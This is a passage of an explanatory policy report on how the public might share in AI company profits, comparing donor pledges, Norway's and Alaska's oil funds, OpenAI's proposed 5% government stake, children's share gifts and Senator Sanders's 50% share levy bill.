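Even if the donors gave away every share, they would decide who benefits. Seger and colleagues distinguish between sharing profits and sharing decisions. Under these pledges, the public might receive a fortune without any say in whether it went to malaria nets, AI safety research or a university.

The usual reply is that private donors can send money where governments won't. This is a serious argument for people in countries with no AI companies, since a donor in San Francisco can pay for a clinic in Malawi. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose books have influenced many technology donors, told the Associated Press that the new wealth is a "once-in-a-lifetime" chance to act on extreme poverty.

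It shows only that the money could cross borders. The San Francisco grants were local, and the US treasury secretary has said that at least one Anthropic co-founder will soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for American children. Neither choice is bad, but people in Malawi have no way to object to either. Larks's suggestion of fixing the beneficiaries of windfall clauses in advance would help here too. The co-founders could sign pledges to named international charities now, while their shares are still locked up, and deliver the stock when the restrictions end.

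## How do Norway's and Alaska's funds work, and what protects them?

The governments of Norway and Alaska controlled their oil before anyone had made money from it, so Norwegians and Alaskans did not have to rely on the generosity of oil companies. Each government puts oil income into a fund that owns shares and other investments. Norway spends a small percentage of its fund every year through the national budget. Alaska spends most of the money it withdraws from its fund on running the state and pays the rest to residents as a yearly dividend.

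Alaska's constitution stops the legislature from spending the fund's principal, but it gives residents no right to a dividend of any particular size. Norway's limit on spending is a guideline that a majority in parliament could drop at any time, but governments have broadly kept to it since 2001.

### How Norway takes its share

Norway proclaimed sovereignty over its continental shelf in 1963, three years before the search for oil began and six years before the discovery of a huge field, a former governor of its central bank told an Irish parliamentary committee (Oireachtas, 2023). Companies needed a state licence to drill, so the state could set the terms.

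Most of the money comes from tax. An oil company pays the ordinary company tax of 22% and then a special tax of 71.8% on what is left. On a profit of 100 kroner, it pays 22 kroner in company tax and 56 in special tax, for a total of 78. Norskpetroleum.no's *The government's revenues* justifies the special tax by the extraordinary returns that oil fields earn. Companies still invest because the 22% they keep of a very large profit can be worth having, and they cannot pump the same oil from a country with lower taxes.

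The state also owns part of many fields directly, paying its share of the costs and receiving the same share of the income. These stakes cover about 30% of the country's oil and gas reserves, according to Petoro, the state company that manages them. Offshore Engineer's *Norwegian Oil Licenses Value at $150b* values the stakes at 1.41 trillion kroner. Finally, the state owns 67% of the oil company Equinor and collects dividends on its shares.

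The government's estimates for 2025 show how much each source brings in:

| Source | Billion kroner | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Company tax and special tax | 373.1 | 57% |
| Direct ownership of fields | 238.9 | 36% |
| Equinor dividend | 34.6 | 5% |
| Environmental taxes and fees | 9.2 | 1% |
| Total | 655.8 | |

So more than 40% of the money comes from things the state owns. The final total for 2025 was slightly higher, and the Norwegian Ministry of Energy's *Revised national budget 2026* (2026) forecasts 686 billion kroner for 2026.

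### How the money reaches the budget

The Norwegian state pays all of its net oil income into the Government Pension Fund Global. Money can leave the fund only as a general transfer to the national budget, equal to the deficit the budget would have without oil. For example, if oil brings in 600 billion kroner and the rest of the budget is 400 billion short, the fund gains 200 billion before investment returns.

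The former central bank governor told the Irish committee that officials had feared the fund would become a second budget, paying for projects that could not win approval in the regular one. Because money can leave the fund only through the regular budget, a minister who wants oil money for a railway has to compete for it with hospitals and schools.

The spending guideline limits the size of the deficit. Over time, the government should spend no more than the fund's expected return after inflation, so that the fund keeps its purchasing power for later generations. Norway first estimated this return at 4% of the fund's value and lowered the estimate to 3% from 2018. For 2026, 3% would have allowed about 638 billion kroner. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Revised National Budget* (2026) puts planned spending at 579 billion, or 2.7%. The proposed budget for 2027 would use 608.4 billion,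 according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026).

The magazine Prospect calculates that the fund holds more than $390,000 for each Norwegian. Three percent of that each year is about $11,700, which people receive as public services instead of a cheque. The Norwegian government expects transfers from the fund to finance about 27% of its central budget in 2026.

### Who runs the fund and what it owns

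Norway's finance ministry sets the investment strategy, and parliament endorses the most important choices, such as keeping 70% of the fund in shares. Norges Bank, the central bank, chooses the individual investments without instructions from the ministry. It stays close to an index of thousands of companies and bonds, slightly more than half of which is American by value. The fund invests only outside Norway.

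Norway's fund was worth 22.014 trillion kroner, or about $2.3 trillion, on September 30, 2026, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). Most of this is profit on investments. Norges Bank Investment Management's *The investments* shows that by the end of June the state had paid in a net 5.6 trillion kroner and the fund had earned 15.2 trillion.

A growing part of those earnings comes from AI. In June, technology companies made up 32.2% of the fund's shares. These holdings were worth about 5.3 trillion kroner, nearly a quarter of the whole fund, and returned 25.3% in the first half of the year. Some of the companies have little to do with AI, but *The Norwegian Pension Fund Hits Pause on Responsible Investing*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, names Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, among the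 firms that make up a large part of the portfolio.

Norway therefore already shares in AI profits without having a leading AI company. Its fund bought shares on the market, so it needed neither a pledge from the companies nor a law to take their stock. Only countries that are already rich can do this. The fund also misses much of the gain from companies that stay private for a long time, because it buys listed shares.

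### Why the spending rule has held

Nobody could sue a Norwegian government for spending 5% of the fund. The rule is protected mainly because all the large parties have accepted it, and successive governments of different parties have helped to write the framework. The ban on investing at home also keeps Norwegian companies from lobbying the fund to buy their shares.

The rule is also fairly easy to follow. The government can spend more than 3% in a recession and is expected to spend less in good years. Because the limit is a percentage of the fund's value, it rises with the stock market. The fund grew from 19.7 trillion kroner to 21.3 trillion during 2025, which raised the 3% limit by about 46 billion kroner. Politicians who want to spend more have usually been able to do so without breaking the rule.

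A long fall in share prices would be a much harder test. If the fund lost 30% of its September value, the 3% limit would be about 462 billion kroner, and the spending proposed for 2027 would be 3.9% of what was left. The government could exceed the limit for a while, but if prices did not recover, it would eventually have to cut spending or raise taxes by almost 150 billion kroner. In *Norges Bank's management of the Government Pension Fund Global*, the bank's governor, Bache (2026), told parliament to prepare for a substantial fall and warned that a rapid recovery might not follow. She also pointed out that a few companies now account for a large share of the fund's equities.

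### Why the ethical rules gave way

The fund's rules on ethical investment had similar political support. In 2021 parliament unanimously affirmed that avoiding companies responsible for serious ethical violations was as important as earning a return. An independent Council on Ethics published advice on which companies to exclude, and Norges Bank's board decided whether to follow it.

In August 2025 Norway's fund sold its shares in the American manufacturer Caterpillar, after the fund's ethics council objected to the use of the company's bulldozers in the war in Gaza. According to The Irish Times' *Norway suspends $2.1tn oil fund’s ethics rules* (2025), the United States publicly expressed concern about the sale. The council planned to look next at technology companies including Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, which a United Nations rapporteur had accused of giving the Israeli government wide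 access to their cloud and AI technology.

Finance minister Jens Stoltenberg feared that the reasoning used for Caterpillar would force the fund to sell up to $230 billion of technology shares, as reported in Bloomberg's *Norway Averted $230 Billion Tech Sale With Oil Fund Ethics Pause* (2025). On November 4, parliament voted 85 to 17 to change the rules, according to Bloomberg's *Norway Lawmakers Back Raising the Bar for Oil Fund Divestments* (2025). The governing Labour Party won with support from the conservative opposition and against its usual allies.

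Temporary guidelines followed three days later. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament’s Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework* (2025) explains that the council can no longer recommend excluding companies and Norges Bank can no longer exclude them. The bank can still raise concerns with companies, vote at their meetings and sell shares within its ordinary investment mandate.

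The pause may become permanent. *Mer butikk, mindre etikk?* (Tollersrud, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a government-appointed committee proposed that the council stop recommending exclusions and that its advice to Norges Bank stay private. The committee also proposed letting the fund buy shares in some makers of nuclear weapons, which drew most of the public anger. *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (Norway's News in English, 2026) quotes Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre as saying that a public consultation will come before the government's own proposal.

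If Norway's fund had sold $230 billion of technology shares, it would have invested the money elsewhere, so the sale would have cost Norway only any extra return those shares went on to earn. If they had beaten the replacement investments by five percentage points a year, for example, the fund would have earned $11.5 billion (about 108 billion kroner) less in the first year. That is nearly a fifth of what the government plans to spend from the fund in 2026.

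Stoltenberg argues that Norway set up a broad index fund to save money, and that the fund would no longer be broad if it had to sell its shares in some of the world's largest companies. He has a point, since few people who supported the ethical rules in 2021 probably expected them to exclude much of the American technology industry. But parliament abandoned a unanimous commitment less than five years after making it, when keeping it looked likely to become expensive and the United States had objected. The spending rule rests on the same kind of agreement, and Norwegian politicians have not yet had to keep to it during a long period of falling budgets.

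### From Alaska's oil to a yearly cheque

Most of Alaska's oil has come from state-owned land. Companies that drill there pay the state a royalty, which is a share of what they produce or of its value. In 1976 voters approved an amendment to the state constitution that puts at least 25% of royalties and similar mineral income into the Permanent Fund. The legislature can spend the rest. Norway deposits all of its government's oil income in its fund before spending any of it.

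Alaska's constitutional amendment allows the state to use the fund's principal only for investments that produce income. The income goes to the state's general budget unless a law provides otherwise. The constitution therefore protects the oil money paid into the fund, but the legislature can spend the fund's earnings.

Since 1982 Alaska has used part of those earnings to pay a dividend to nearly every resident. The state budget now depends too heavily on the fund for the dividend to take priority. Juneau Empire's *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025) describes an $83 billion fund that pays for 50–60% of state operations. The 2025 dividend was expected to cost $685.3 million, which is less than 1% of the fund's value but more than the state spends on any department except education and health.

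### What Alaska's constitution leaves open

For more than three decades, Alaska generally calculated the dividend using a formula in state law based on five years of the fund's earnings. In 2016, with low oil prices having left a large budget deficit, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about $666 million of the money for dividends, which cut the payment roughly in half, to $1,022.

State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued, arguing that the formula moved money to the dividend automatically, so the governor had nothing to veto. In *Wielechowski v. State* (2017) Alaska's Supreme Court ruled against them. The state constitution generally forbids reserving revenue for a particular purpose in advance, and the court held that the 1976 amendment exempted deposits into the fund but not dividends. The legislature must therefore approve money for the dividend every year, as for any other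 state programme, and the governor can veto it.

A 2018 law then capped the state's annual draw from the fund's earnings at 5.25% of the fund's average value over five earlier years, and the cap later fell to 5%. The law did not settle how to divide the draw between dividends and public services. Five percent of the fund's $83 billion is about $4.2 billion, and residents received about a sixth of that amount as dividends in 2025. The actual draw is usually lower than this estimate when the fund has been growing, because it is based on the average of earlier years.

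The legislature has set the dividend in budget negotiations since 2017, according to Petersburg Pilot's *PFD plus energy rebate confirmed at $1,702, direct deposits on Oct. 3* (2024). In some years it has added money to help with energy bills:

| Year | Dividend | Energy payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $2,622 | $662 | $3,284 |
| 2023 | About $1,300 | None | About $1,300 |
| 2024 | $1,404 | $298 | $1,702 |
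| 2025 | $1,000 | None | $1,000 |
| 2026 | $1,000 | $200 | $1,200 |

An Alaskan family of four received more than $13,000 in dividends in 2022 (Thiessen, *Alaska dropped over $3,000 in each resident's bank account on Tuesday*, 2022) and $4,000, or $1,000 each, in 2025 (Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division, *2026 PFD Amount*, 2026). The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000, which would be worth more than $3,000 today.

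The two largest payments in this table, in 2022 and 2024, came in election years. The Juneau Empire noted in 2025 that lawmakers had approved larger dividends in election years since 2020. Voters evidently have some influence over the amount, although the payment is still far below its 2022 level. Alaska's dividend shows that a large and popular payment can shrink without anyone breaking the law. Supporters could protect it in the constitution, but two-thirds of each house of the legislature and then a majority of voters would have to approve the change.

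An American AI fund that promised citizens a dividend would face the same problem if Congress created it by ordinary law. Protecting the fund's shares would not protect the dividend payments. Trust law would give the beneficiaries of a Windfall Trust a stronger claim. Norwegians have even less of a personal claim than Alaskans, since no law has ever entitled them to a payment.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

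Supporters of an AI wealth fund often cite Norway and Alaska. Those funds are better models for managing and spending the money than for raising it, which is the difficult part. An independent manager can hold AI shares as easily as any others, and a government could copy Norway's spending rule.

Norway owned its oil from the start, and it could tax oil profits at 78% because oil fields cannot move. An AI company taxed at that rate would keep $22 of a $100 profit, but it would keep $75 if it could book the profit in a country with a 25% tax. To do so, it might only need to transfer software rights to another company, which could also defeat a windfall clause.

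A royalty is also simpler to measure than an AI profit. Alaska can count barrels and look up the price of oil. But Microsoft uses AI in software it already sold, and nobody can say exactly how much of the profit comes from the AI. Prospect points out that AI companies also buy from and invest in one another. Nvidia invests in OpenAI, for example, and OpenAI spends the money on Nvidia's chips. A tax collector could see large revenues at both companies without learning how much outside customers were paying for AI.

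Some of the companies may also have no profit to share. Prospect notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have struggled to make money, although Anthropic reported a profitable second quarter in 2026. A tax on profits collects nothing from a company that makes a loss. Direct ownership on the Norwegian model could even cost the public money, because the state pays its part of the investment in each field. Stock in an AI company is a good thing to ask for because it wouldn't require the state to fund the company's investments, and it can be valuable before the company makes any profit.

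But a share does not necessarily produce cash. Cameron objects that technology companies pay very small dividends because they reinvest their profits, and that the 5% annual payout Bernie Sanders has promised is about ten times their typical yield. The fund would have to sell shares to make up the difference. If it sold 5% of its holding every year, it would have 60% of its original shares left after ten years. The holding would keep its value only if the share price rose by about 5.3% a year.

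This problem is manageable for a fund whose shares are growing quickly in value. Norway's fund does not rely on dividends alone either. It received about 275 billion kroner in dividends in 2025, less than 2% of the value of its shares. But selling shares becomes a problem if the public also wants to keep the votes that come with them.

The larger difference is that Norway's fund reduces the country's dependence on oil, while an AI fund would concentrate public money in one industry. A public stake in OpenAI would be more like Norway's 67% stake in Equinor, which the state holds outside the fund. To follow Norway's example fully, a government would gradually sell its AI shares and buy a broad range of other investments.

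There is a reasonable argument against diversifying an AI fund in this way. Norway's economy suffers when the oil price falls, so it makes sense for its fund to own other things. Workers whose jobs AI might replace are in the opposite position, because AI shares would probably rise if AI lowered their wages. For them, a concentrated stake in AI would be a kind of insurance. It would pay badly if AI did worse than expected, but they would then be more likely to still have their jobs.

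Norway also saves its oil money because the oil will run out. AI profits might last indefinitely, in which case there is less reason to save most of them, and a fund that spent 3% a year would be too cautious. Alternatively, competition might soon remove those profits, and the fund's main asset could lose most of its value before the public had received much. The United States would also start from a worse position than Norway because it runs a budget deficit, so it would have to borrow money to buy AI shares.

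### What governments could charge AI companies for

Supporters of a public claim reply that AI companies also depend on things the public provides. Sanders argues that citizens should share in the wealth because AI systems are built on the collective cultural work of creators at home and abroad. Governments have also paid for much of the research behind computing. They grant permits for data centres, influence the supply of electricity and decide who may sell to their citizens.

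These contributions are real, but they give a government very different amounts of bargaining power. Norway could refuse a licence to any company that rejected its terms, but an AI company already has most of what the public gave it. It has copied the books and websites, and its engineers have read the publicly funded research. A legislature could still demand payment, but that would be a new tax on something the company had already received. People everywhere could also make the claim based on culture, so it is a weak argument for sending all the money to one country's treasury.

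Permits and electricity are closer to oil because companies need more of them every year. A government could approve a data centre in return for shares, or charge a royalty on the power it uses. Electricity is as easy to measure as barrels of oil. A data centre that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, so a charge of one cent per kilowatt-hour would raise about $88 million. The company would owe the same amount whether it made a loss or its profits rose a hundredfold, so shares would be better if the aim is to capture an extreme profit.

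Once a company has built a data centre, it cannot easily move it, which strengthens the government's position for a time. But the company can build the next one elsewhere, because a data centre needs only land, power and a good connection, whereas an oil company has to go where the oil is. Governments that want the jobs may therefore compete to offer the lowest price. If suitable sites became scarce, their owners could charge much more.

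Access to local customers is probably a government's strongest bargaining tool, because no other country can offer the same customers. A charge on local sales would not depend on where the company kept its software or booked its profit, and countries without AI companies could use it too. Countries with large markets could ask for much more than those with small ones. An AI company would lose little revenue if a poor country shut it out, although a group of countries acting together might have more leverage.

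This kind of leverage may also weaken as AI improves. A country can credibly threaten to exclude a company's products when it can manage without them. If its hospitals, banks and government offices come to depend on those products, the company would know that carrying out the threat would hurt the country too.

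## What would a donated stake in AI companies give the public?

An AI company can give a government shares before any law requires it to. Sam Altman has reportedly discussed giving the United States 5% of OpenAI and wants the other leading American AI developers to give the same. At the $852 billion valuation from OpenAI's March 2026 funding round, 5% is worth $42.6 billion, or about $125 for each American. By early December, no AI company was known to have given the government any shares.

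### How the offer came about

The Public Wealth Fund in OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper would give a stake to every citizen, including those with no investments. According to the passage Noema quotes, it would hold a broad mix of long-term assets, covering AI companies and businesses that use their products, and could pay its returns directly to citizens. The paper leaves open where the starting money would come from and suggests that policymakers and AI companies work that out together.

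In an earlier, more specific proposal, Altman suggested taxing companies above a certain valuation at 2.5% of their market value every year, payable in shares. If a company issued new shares to pay the tax, the public fund would own just under 5% of it after two years and about 22% after ten. A single gift of 5% would therefore give the public a much smaller stake over time.

Altman had been privately pitching a government stake to Trump administration officials for months before Senator Sanders announced his 50% share levy in early June, Fortune (2026) reported. He then met Sanders too, according to Cappelletti and Kim (2026). President Trump liked the idea of a small stake. He told reporters on June 5 that it "almost becomes a partnership with the American public" and would make people rich (Axios, *Trump: U.S. stake in AI giants "could be a beautiful thing"*, 2026).

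The Financial Times reported the 5% figure in early July. The companies would put their shares into a fund modelled on Alaska's, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. A source told Axios that the talks were very preliminary (*OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, 2026). The shares might instead go into Trump Accounts, a federal savings programme for children.

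A few days later, PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that Anthropic had not discussed a stake with the White House. Anthropic has supported similar policies in general terms. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists sovereign wealth models and equity sharing among the measures a country might need if AI caused unprecedented unemployment, though the company says it is less certain about the right answers in that case. Axios also cites an Anthropic paper that supports "universal pre-distributive capital accounts", which would give people investments before AI had widened the gap between owners and workers, with priority for people whose jobs are most exposed. In October, Anthropic committed 5% of its own shares to a fund it owns.

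If OpenAI will donate shares only when its rivals do, any one of them can block the plan by refusing. Congress could solve this by requiring every company to contribute, but the shares would then be a tax rather than a donation.

### What 5% would be worth

The table below divides the stake among 342 million Americans and assumes that the fund pays out 4% of its value each year. It values Anthropic at about $1.4 trillion, based on the $83 price of its share offering. For the leading companies as a group, it uses Sanders's estimate that his 50% levy would create a $7 trillion fund, which implies that the companies covered by the levy are worth about $14 trillion.

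| Companies giving 5% | Combined value | 5% stake | Per American, once | Per American, each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $852 billion | $42.6 billion | $125 | $5 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | $2.26 trillion | $113 billion | $330 | $13 |
| All companies under the Sanders bill | $14 trillion | $700 billion | $2,050 | $82 |
| OpenAI, after a tenfold rise | $8.52 trillion | $426 billion | $1,250 | $50 |
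| OpenAI and Anthropic, after a tenfold rise | $22.6 trillion | $1.13 trillion | $3,300 | $132 |
| All companies, after a tenfold rise | $140 trillion | $7 trillion | $20,500 | $819 |

The one-time and yearly amounts are alternatives, since a fund that hands out all its shares has nothing left to pay dividends from. Even in the last row, each person gets less per year than Alaska's 2026 dividend of $1,000. A 5% stake could pay every American $1,000 a year only if the companies were worth about $171 trillion, which is over 40% more than the world economy now produces in a year.

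The public already has a claim on AI profits through corporate tax. A 5% stake entitles its owner to 5% of profits after the 21% federal tax, so for a profitable company it is worth about as much as raising the tax rate to 25%. This helps explain why Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser quoted by Axios, wrote "JUST. TAX. THEM." However, a profits tax collects nothing from a company that is losing money.

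A stake would also bring in money much earlier than a windfall clause. Nvidia's net income is running at about $261 billion a year, and 5% of that is $13 billion. Under the 2020 windfall function, which counts profit before tax, Nvidia would owe only about $1.9 billion on its operating income of about $310 billion a year. The clause would collect more at extreme profits, because the stake would stay at 5%, or shrink, however rich the firm became. The firm earning $5 trillion in the 2060 example would owe $488 billion under the clause, while a 5% stake would entitle the public to about $198 billion after tax.

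People outside the United States would get nothing from the stake and might pay for part of it. If OpenAI created new shares for the government, every existing owner's portion would fall by a twentieth. Assuming the OpenAI Foundation still owned 26%, its stake would drop to 24.7%, a loss of about $11 billion. The foundation is a charity meant to benefit all of humanity, but it would bear more than a quarter of the cost of a gift to Americans. OpenAI's other investors could avoid this by donating shares they already own.

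### What the government has done before

The Trump administration already owns part of the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 it took a 9.9% stake by converting money the government still owed Intel into about $8.9 billion of equity, as the newsletter writer Morin (2026) describes. The money had been awarded under a defence programme and the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories. The government received new shares at $20.47 each, below the market price.

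Intel's share price had risen nearly 400% by July 2026, according to Axios. That would make the government's stake worth about $44 billion, slightly more than the value of a 5% stake in OpenAI. But the government owns the shares, and no law entitles Americans to a payment from them.

The CHIPS Act gave the Commerce Department money to award but did not expressly mention taking shares in return. Intel was unlikely to sue because it had agreed to exchange shares for unpaid grants, though it did so under some pressure, as Trump had called for its chief executive to resign two weeks earlier. The administration would find it hard to repeat this with OpenAI, which has no comparable unpaid grants to convert. Axios reported that a deal with the AI developers would probably need an act of Congress.

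Also in August 2025, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences. The legal basis was much weaker. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 law on export controls forbids the government to charge for licence applications. In January 2026 the administration put a 25% tariff on some advanced chips entering the United States, including chips on their way to buyers in China. A law on imports and national security gives the president clearer authority for that tariff.

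The chipmakers agreed to pay because they could not sell without a licence. Revenue sharing of this kind lasts only as long as the company needs the licence. But it brings in cash immediately, and the company cannot dilute it by issuing shares.

Trump ordered a plan for an American sovereign wealth fund before any of these deals. His order of February 3, 2025, gave the treasury and commerce secretaries 90 days to recommend how to finance, invest and govern one, and to say whether it would need new legislation. Only Congress can authorise a new fund to spend public money. Sixteen months after the order, Stan (2026) reported in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that no legal mechanism existed for giving the public equity in AI companies.

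Accepting a gift would be simpler, but under existing law it would not create the fund Altman describes. Under the general statute on gifts to the Treasury, the department can accept shares only if it sells them and uses the proceeds to reduce the public debt. A $42.6 billion gift from OpenAI would reduce that debt by roughly 0.1%.

### Before and after the shares change hands

Until OpenAI transfers the shares, it can withdraw or reduce the offer. There was no signed term sheet in June, according to WinBuzzer's *OpenAI Pitches Government Stake Ahead of IPO* (2026), and in July the talks were still at an early stage. OpenAI has the most reason to be generous while it needs something from Washington. If it gets that before the transfer, it could back out, and the public would have no claim to enforce.

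After the transfer, the government would own the shares, and OpenAI could not simply take them back, even if Altman left or the company changed its mind about sharing profits. This makes a donated stake much more secure than a pledge. Individual citizens' benefit is less secure than the government's ownership, because a later Congress could sell the shares and spend the money on something else.

The company would still have a lot of control over what the donated shares were worth. Suppose the government owns 5 of a company's 100 shares, each worth $1, and the company issues 25 more. The government's stake falls from 5% to 4%, but whether it loses money depends on what the company gets for the new shares. If investors pay $1 for each new share, the company is worth $125 and the government's stake is still worth $5. If the company gives the new shares to insiders for free, the company is still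 worth $100 and the government's stake is worth only $4.

AI companies sell new shares to pay for computers, and they pay staff partly in stock. Selling shares should not hurt the government if the price is fair. Paying staff in stock isn't a pure loss to other shareholders, because the company gets valuable work in return. But if staff pay alone diluted every other owner's stake by 3% a year, the government's 5% would fall to about 3.7% after ten years. A windfall might not arrive until then.

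A company would not have to pay dividends on donated shares. Intel had suspended its dividend in 2024, so its shares provided no regular cash when the government acquired them. To pay each American $5 a year from an OpenAI stake, the fund would need $1.7 billion in cash annually and would probably have to sell shares to get it. Selling them would be difficult before OpenAI goes public, because private companies usually restrict who can buy their stock.

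Investors in private companies often negotiate protection against these problems. The government could ask for extra shares whenever the company issued stock below a fair price, the same dividend per share as the founders, and the right to sell whenever the founders sold. It would have to get these terms in writing before accepting the gift, since the company would have little reason to agree to them afterwards. If the company became dominant, the government would also need courts strong enough to enforce the terms.

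### Why a company might offer

OpenAI presents the stake as a way to share the gains from AI with people who own no stock. The richest 10% of Americans own 93% of all equities, according to Noema. A fund would give the other 90% an asset that rises in value when AI companies do well, including when those companies are replacing workers.

Many observers suspect other motives. The offer became public days after Washington had delayed the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model. Investors told Axios that the offer looked like a publicity stunt, and one who has money in both OpenAI and Anthropic called it more of a "political move" to gain favour with the administration. Morin objects that in any other regulated industry, ethics rules exist to prevent companies from making this sort of transfer to their regulators. A government with shares in OpenAI would also have a financial interest in approving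 its models.

OpenAI's owners could recoup the value of a donated stake without any explicit favour from the government. If they give up 5%, they break even when the company's value rises by 5.3%, because 95% of the higher value equals 100% of the old one. At a valuation of $852 billion, that is about $45 billion. Investors might pay that much more if they thought Washington would approve models faster, or would be reluctant to let a company it partly owned fail.

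*Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. OpenAI was also under pressure as it prepared to sell shares to the public, which *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial* (Salvaggio, 2026) had already pointed out when the April paper was released.

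The timing is weaker evidence than it seems. Altman was pitching a government stake in 2025, long before the dispute over GPT-5.6, so he did not invent the idea to end it. The size of the offer raises more doubt about how much OpenAI wants to share. By Matt Levine's estimate of the old profit caps, OpenAI's nonprofit gave up a claim in 2025 that would be worth about $358 billion more than its new stake at an $852 billion valuation. The government's 5% would be about 12% of that. (If the caps had really started to rise by 20% a year, the nonprofit's old claim would be worth nothing at this valuation, and the comparison would favour OpenAI.)

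OpenAI's directors would also have to show that the gift was reasonable, and $42.6 billion is a lot for a business that has struggled to make money. Their best defence would probably be the same point critics make, that good relations with Washington are worth the price to OpenAI.

Some opponents dislike government ownership whatever the motive. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called the Sanders levy a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalisation (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*). A strategist at a decentralised computing network told Axios that a stake would give one company a government stamp of approval and hurt its competitors. If every leading developer gave the same 5%, that objection would apply mainly to start-ups and developers of free models.

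Donated shares would be worth the same even if the company gave them for selfish reasons. Its motives matter before the transfer, when the public has to rely on the company still wanting to give. They also matter if the company expects favours in return that cost the public more than $125 per person.

### Shares for children instead

Since September, business leaders have promised shares to children rather than to the government. On September 30 the Treasury changed its rules to let individuals donate stock to Trump Accounts if the recipients keep it for at least five years, according to *Billionaires are giving your kid stock. Should you say thank you?* (Brady, 2026). In October Elon Musk promised every American under 18 one share in SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. At $147.96 a share, that would cost about $10.7 billion.

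*Trump Accounts explained* (Revell, 2026) reported that by November 30 the terms had changed, and SpaceX and Musk were now going to give two shares to every active Trump Account. At the October price, each child with an active account would get about $296, and other children would get nothing. The new promise costs less than the old one if fewer than half of American children have active accounts. Musk could change the terms because nobody had a contract for the original gift.

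Once the shares are in an account, they belong to the child, and Congress cannot redirect them in an ordinary budget vote, as it could money in a government fund. Dividing OpenAI's 5% among America's roughly 72 million children would give each child about $590 in shares. Adults would get none, although AI may replace their jobs first. The child would own stock in a single company and could not sell it for five years, even if the company was failing. Brady also notes that families cannot refuse a particular company's shares.

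The public would pay for part of these gifts through lost tax. A founder who sold $100 million of shares that had cost almost nothing would owe about $24 million in federal tax and could give away only the rest. A founder who donates the shares instead avoids that tax and can also deduct their full market value. The children pay income tax when they sell the shares.

These donors can also choose which children benefit. SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, has promised shares to more than two million children, with somewhat more emphasis on those near her home in central Texas, where the company has faced lawsuits and protests.

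## Could a government take the shares by law?

A legislature can try to take shares in AI companies without the companies' consent by making the transfer a tax. The most detailed plan for this is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a U.S. Senate bill that would give the federal government half of every large AI company. The Supreme Court would probably strike it down as written. A smaller tax that companies could choose to pay in cash would be more likely to survive.

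The bill, listed in the U.S. Senate record as S. 4825, also has poor prospects in Congress. Fortune reported that Sanders had no cosponsors when he introduced it on June 18, 2026. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. If it has not become law when the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and Sanders will have to reintroduce it.

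### Which companies would pay, and how much

The levy would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI data centres, computing equipment for AI, advanced robotics or large AI models. A model counts as large if training it took at least 10 trillion trillion arithmetic operations. The Treasury would adjust this threshold every year as training became more efficient. The levy would therefore cover Nvidia and many data-centre operators as well as OpenAI and Anthropic.

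A company with 100 shares would have to create another 100 and give them to the government, as the think tank American Action Forum explains in *An End to AI Competition?*. The government would then own half the company, whereas creating only 50 shares would give it a third. Existing shareholders would keep all their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company. The bill would override any company charter that forbids issuing the new shares. A company that handed over too few shares would owe a penalty, apparently meant to raise the government's stake to 60%.

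The levy has no brackets, so a company with $199 million of AI sales would owe nothing, while one with $201 million would owe half of its shares. A start-up near the threshold would have a strong reason to turn customers away. O'Keefe and colleagues used marginal rates in their windfall function to avoid this jump.

Companies such as Google and Microsoft would first have 90 days to separate their AI business from everything else. No company outside AI could own part of an AI company, so Microsoft would have to give up its 27% of OpenAI.

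The split would create a new way to avoid sharing profits, because the same shareholders could own both halves while the government had a stake in only one. If Google's AI business licensed its models cheaply to Google's search business, the profit would go to the search business, in which the public had no share. Bridge described a similar way around a windfall clause. In *Sharing the Algorithm*, the law article behind the Sanders bill, Bearer-Friend and Polcz acknowledge that companies could shift profits this way if the public owned part of a separate AI unit. The government's directors could at least object to such deals.

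### Who would run the fund

A seven-member commission within the Treasury would manage the shares. The president would choose its members from lists supplied by the leaders of the Senate and House majorities, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to the same party. Members would serve five years, could not own shares in the companies, and could not work for any of them until five years after leaving the commission.

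The commission would vote the shares and appoint as many directors as the shares allowed. These directors could put worker welfare, public safety or the environment ahead of profit, and other shareholders could not sue them for doing so. The government would receive every class of share in proportion, including founders' special voting stock. At Anthropic, this would presumably mean creating a second share like the single one that carries 50.1% of most votes.

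Bearer-Friend and Polcz did not envision a controlling stake. Sanders chose a much higher rate than their article implies.

### Whether the fund could pay everyone $1,000

Sanders's arithmetic is right as far as it goes. He expects a fund worth $7 trillion to pay out 5% a year, which is $350 billion, or $1,023 for each of 342 million Americans before the cost of running the fund. The payment would shrink if AI shares fell:

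| Fall in AI share prices | Value of the fund | 5% payout | Per American |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,023 |
| 30% | $4.9 trillion | $245 billion | $716 |
| 50% | $3.5 trillion | $175 billion | $512 |
| 80% | $1.4 trillion | $70 billion | $205 |

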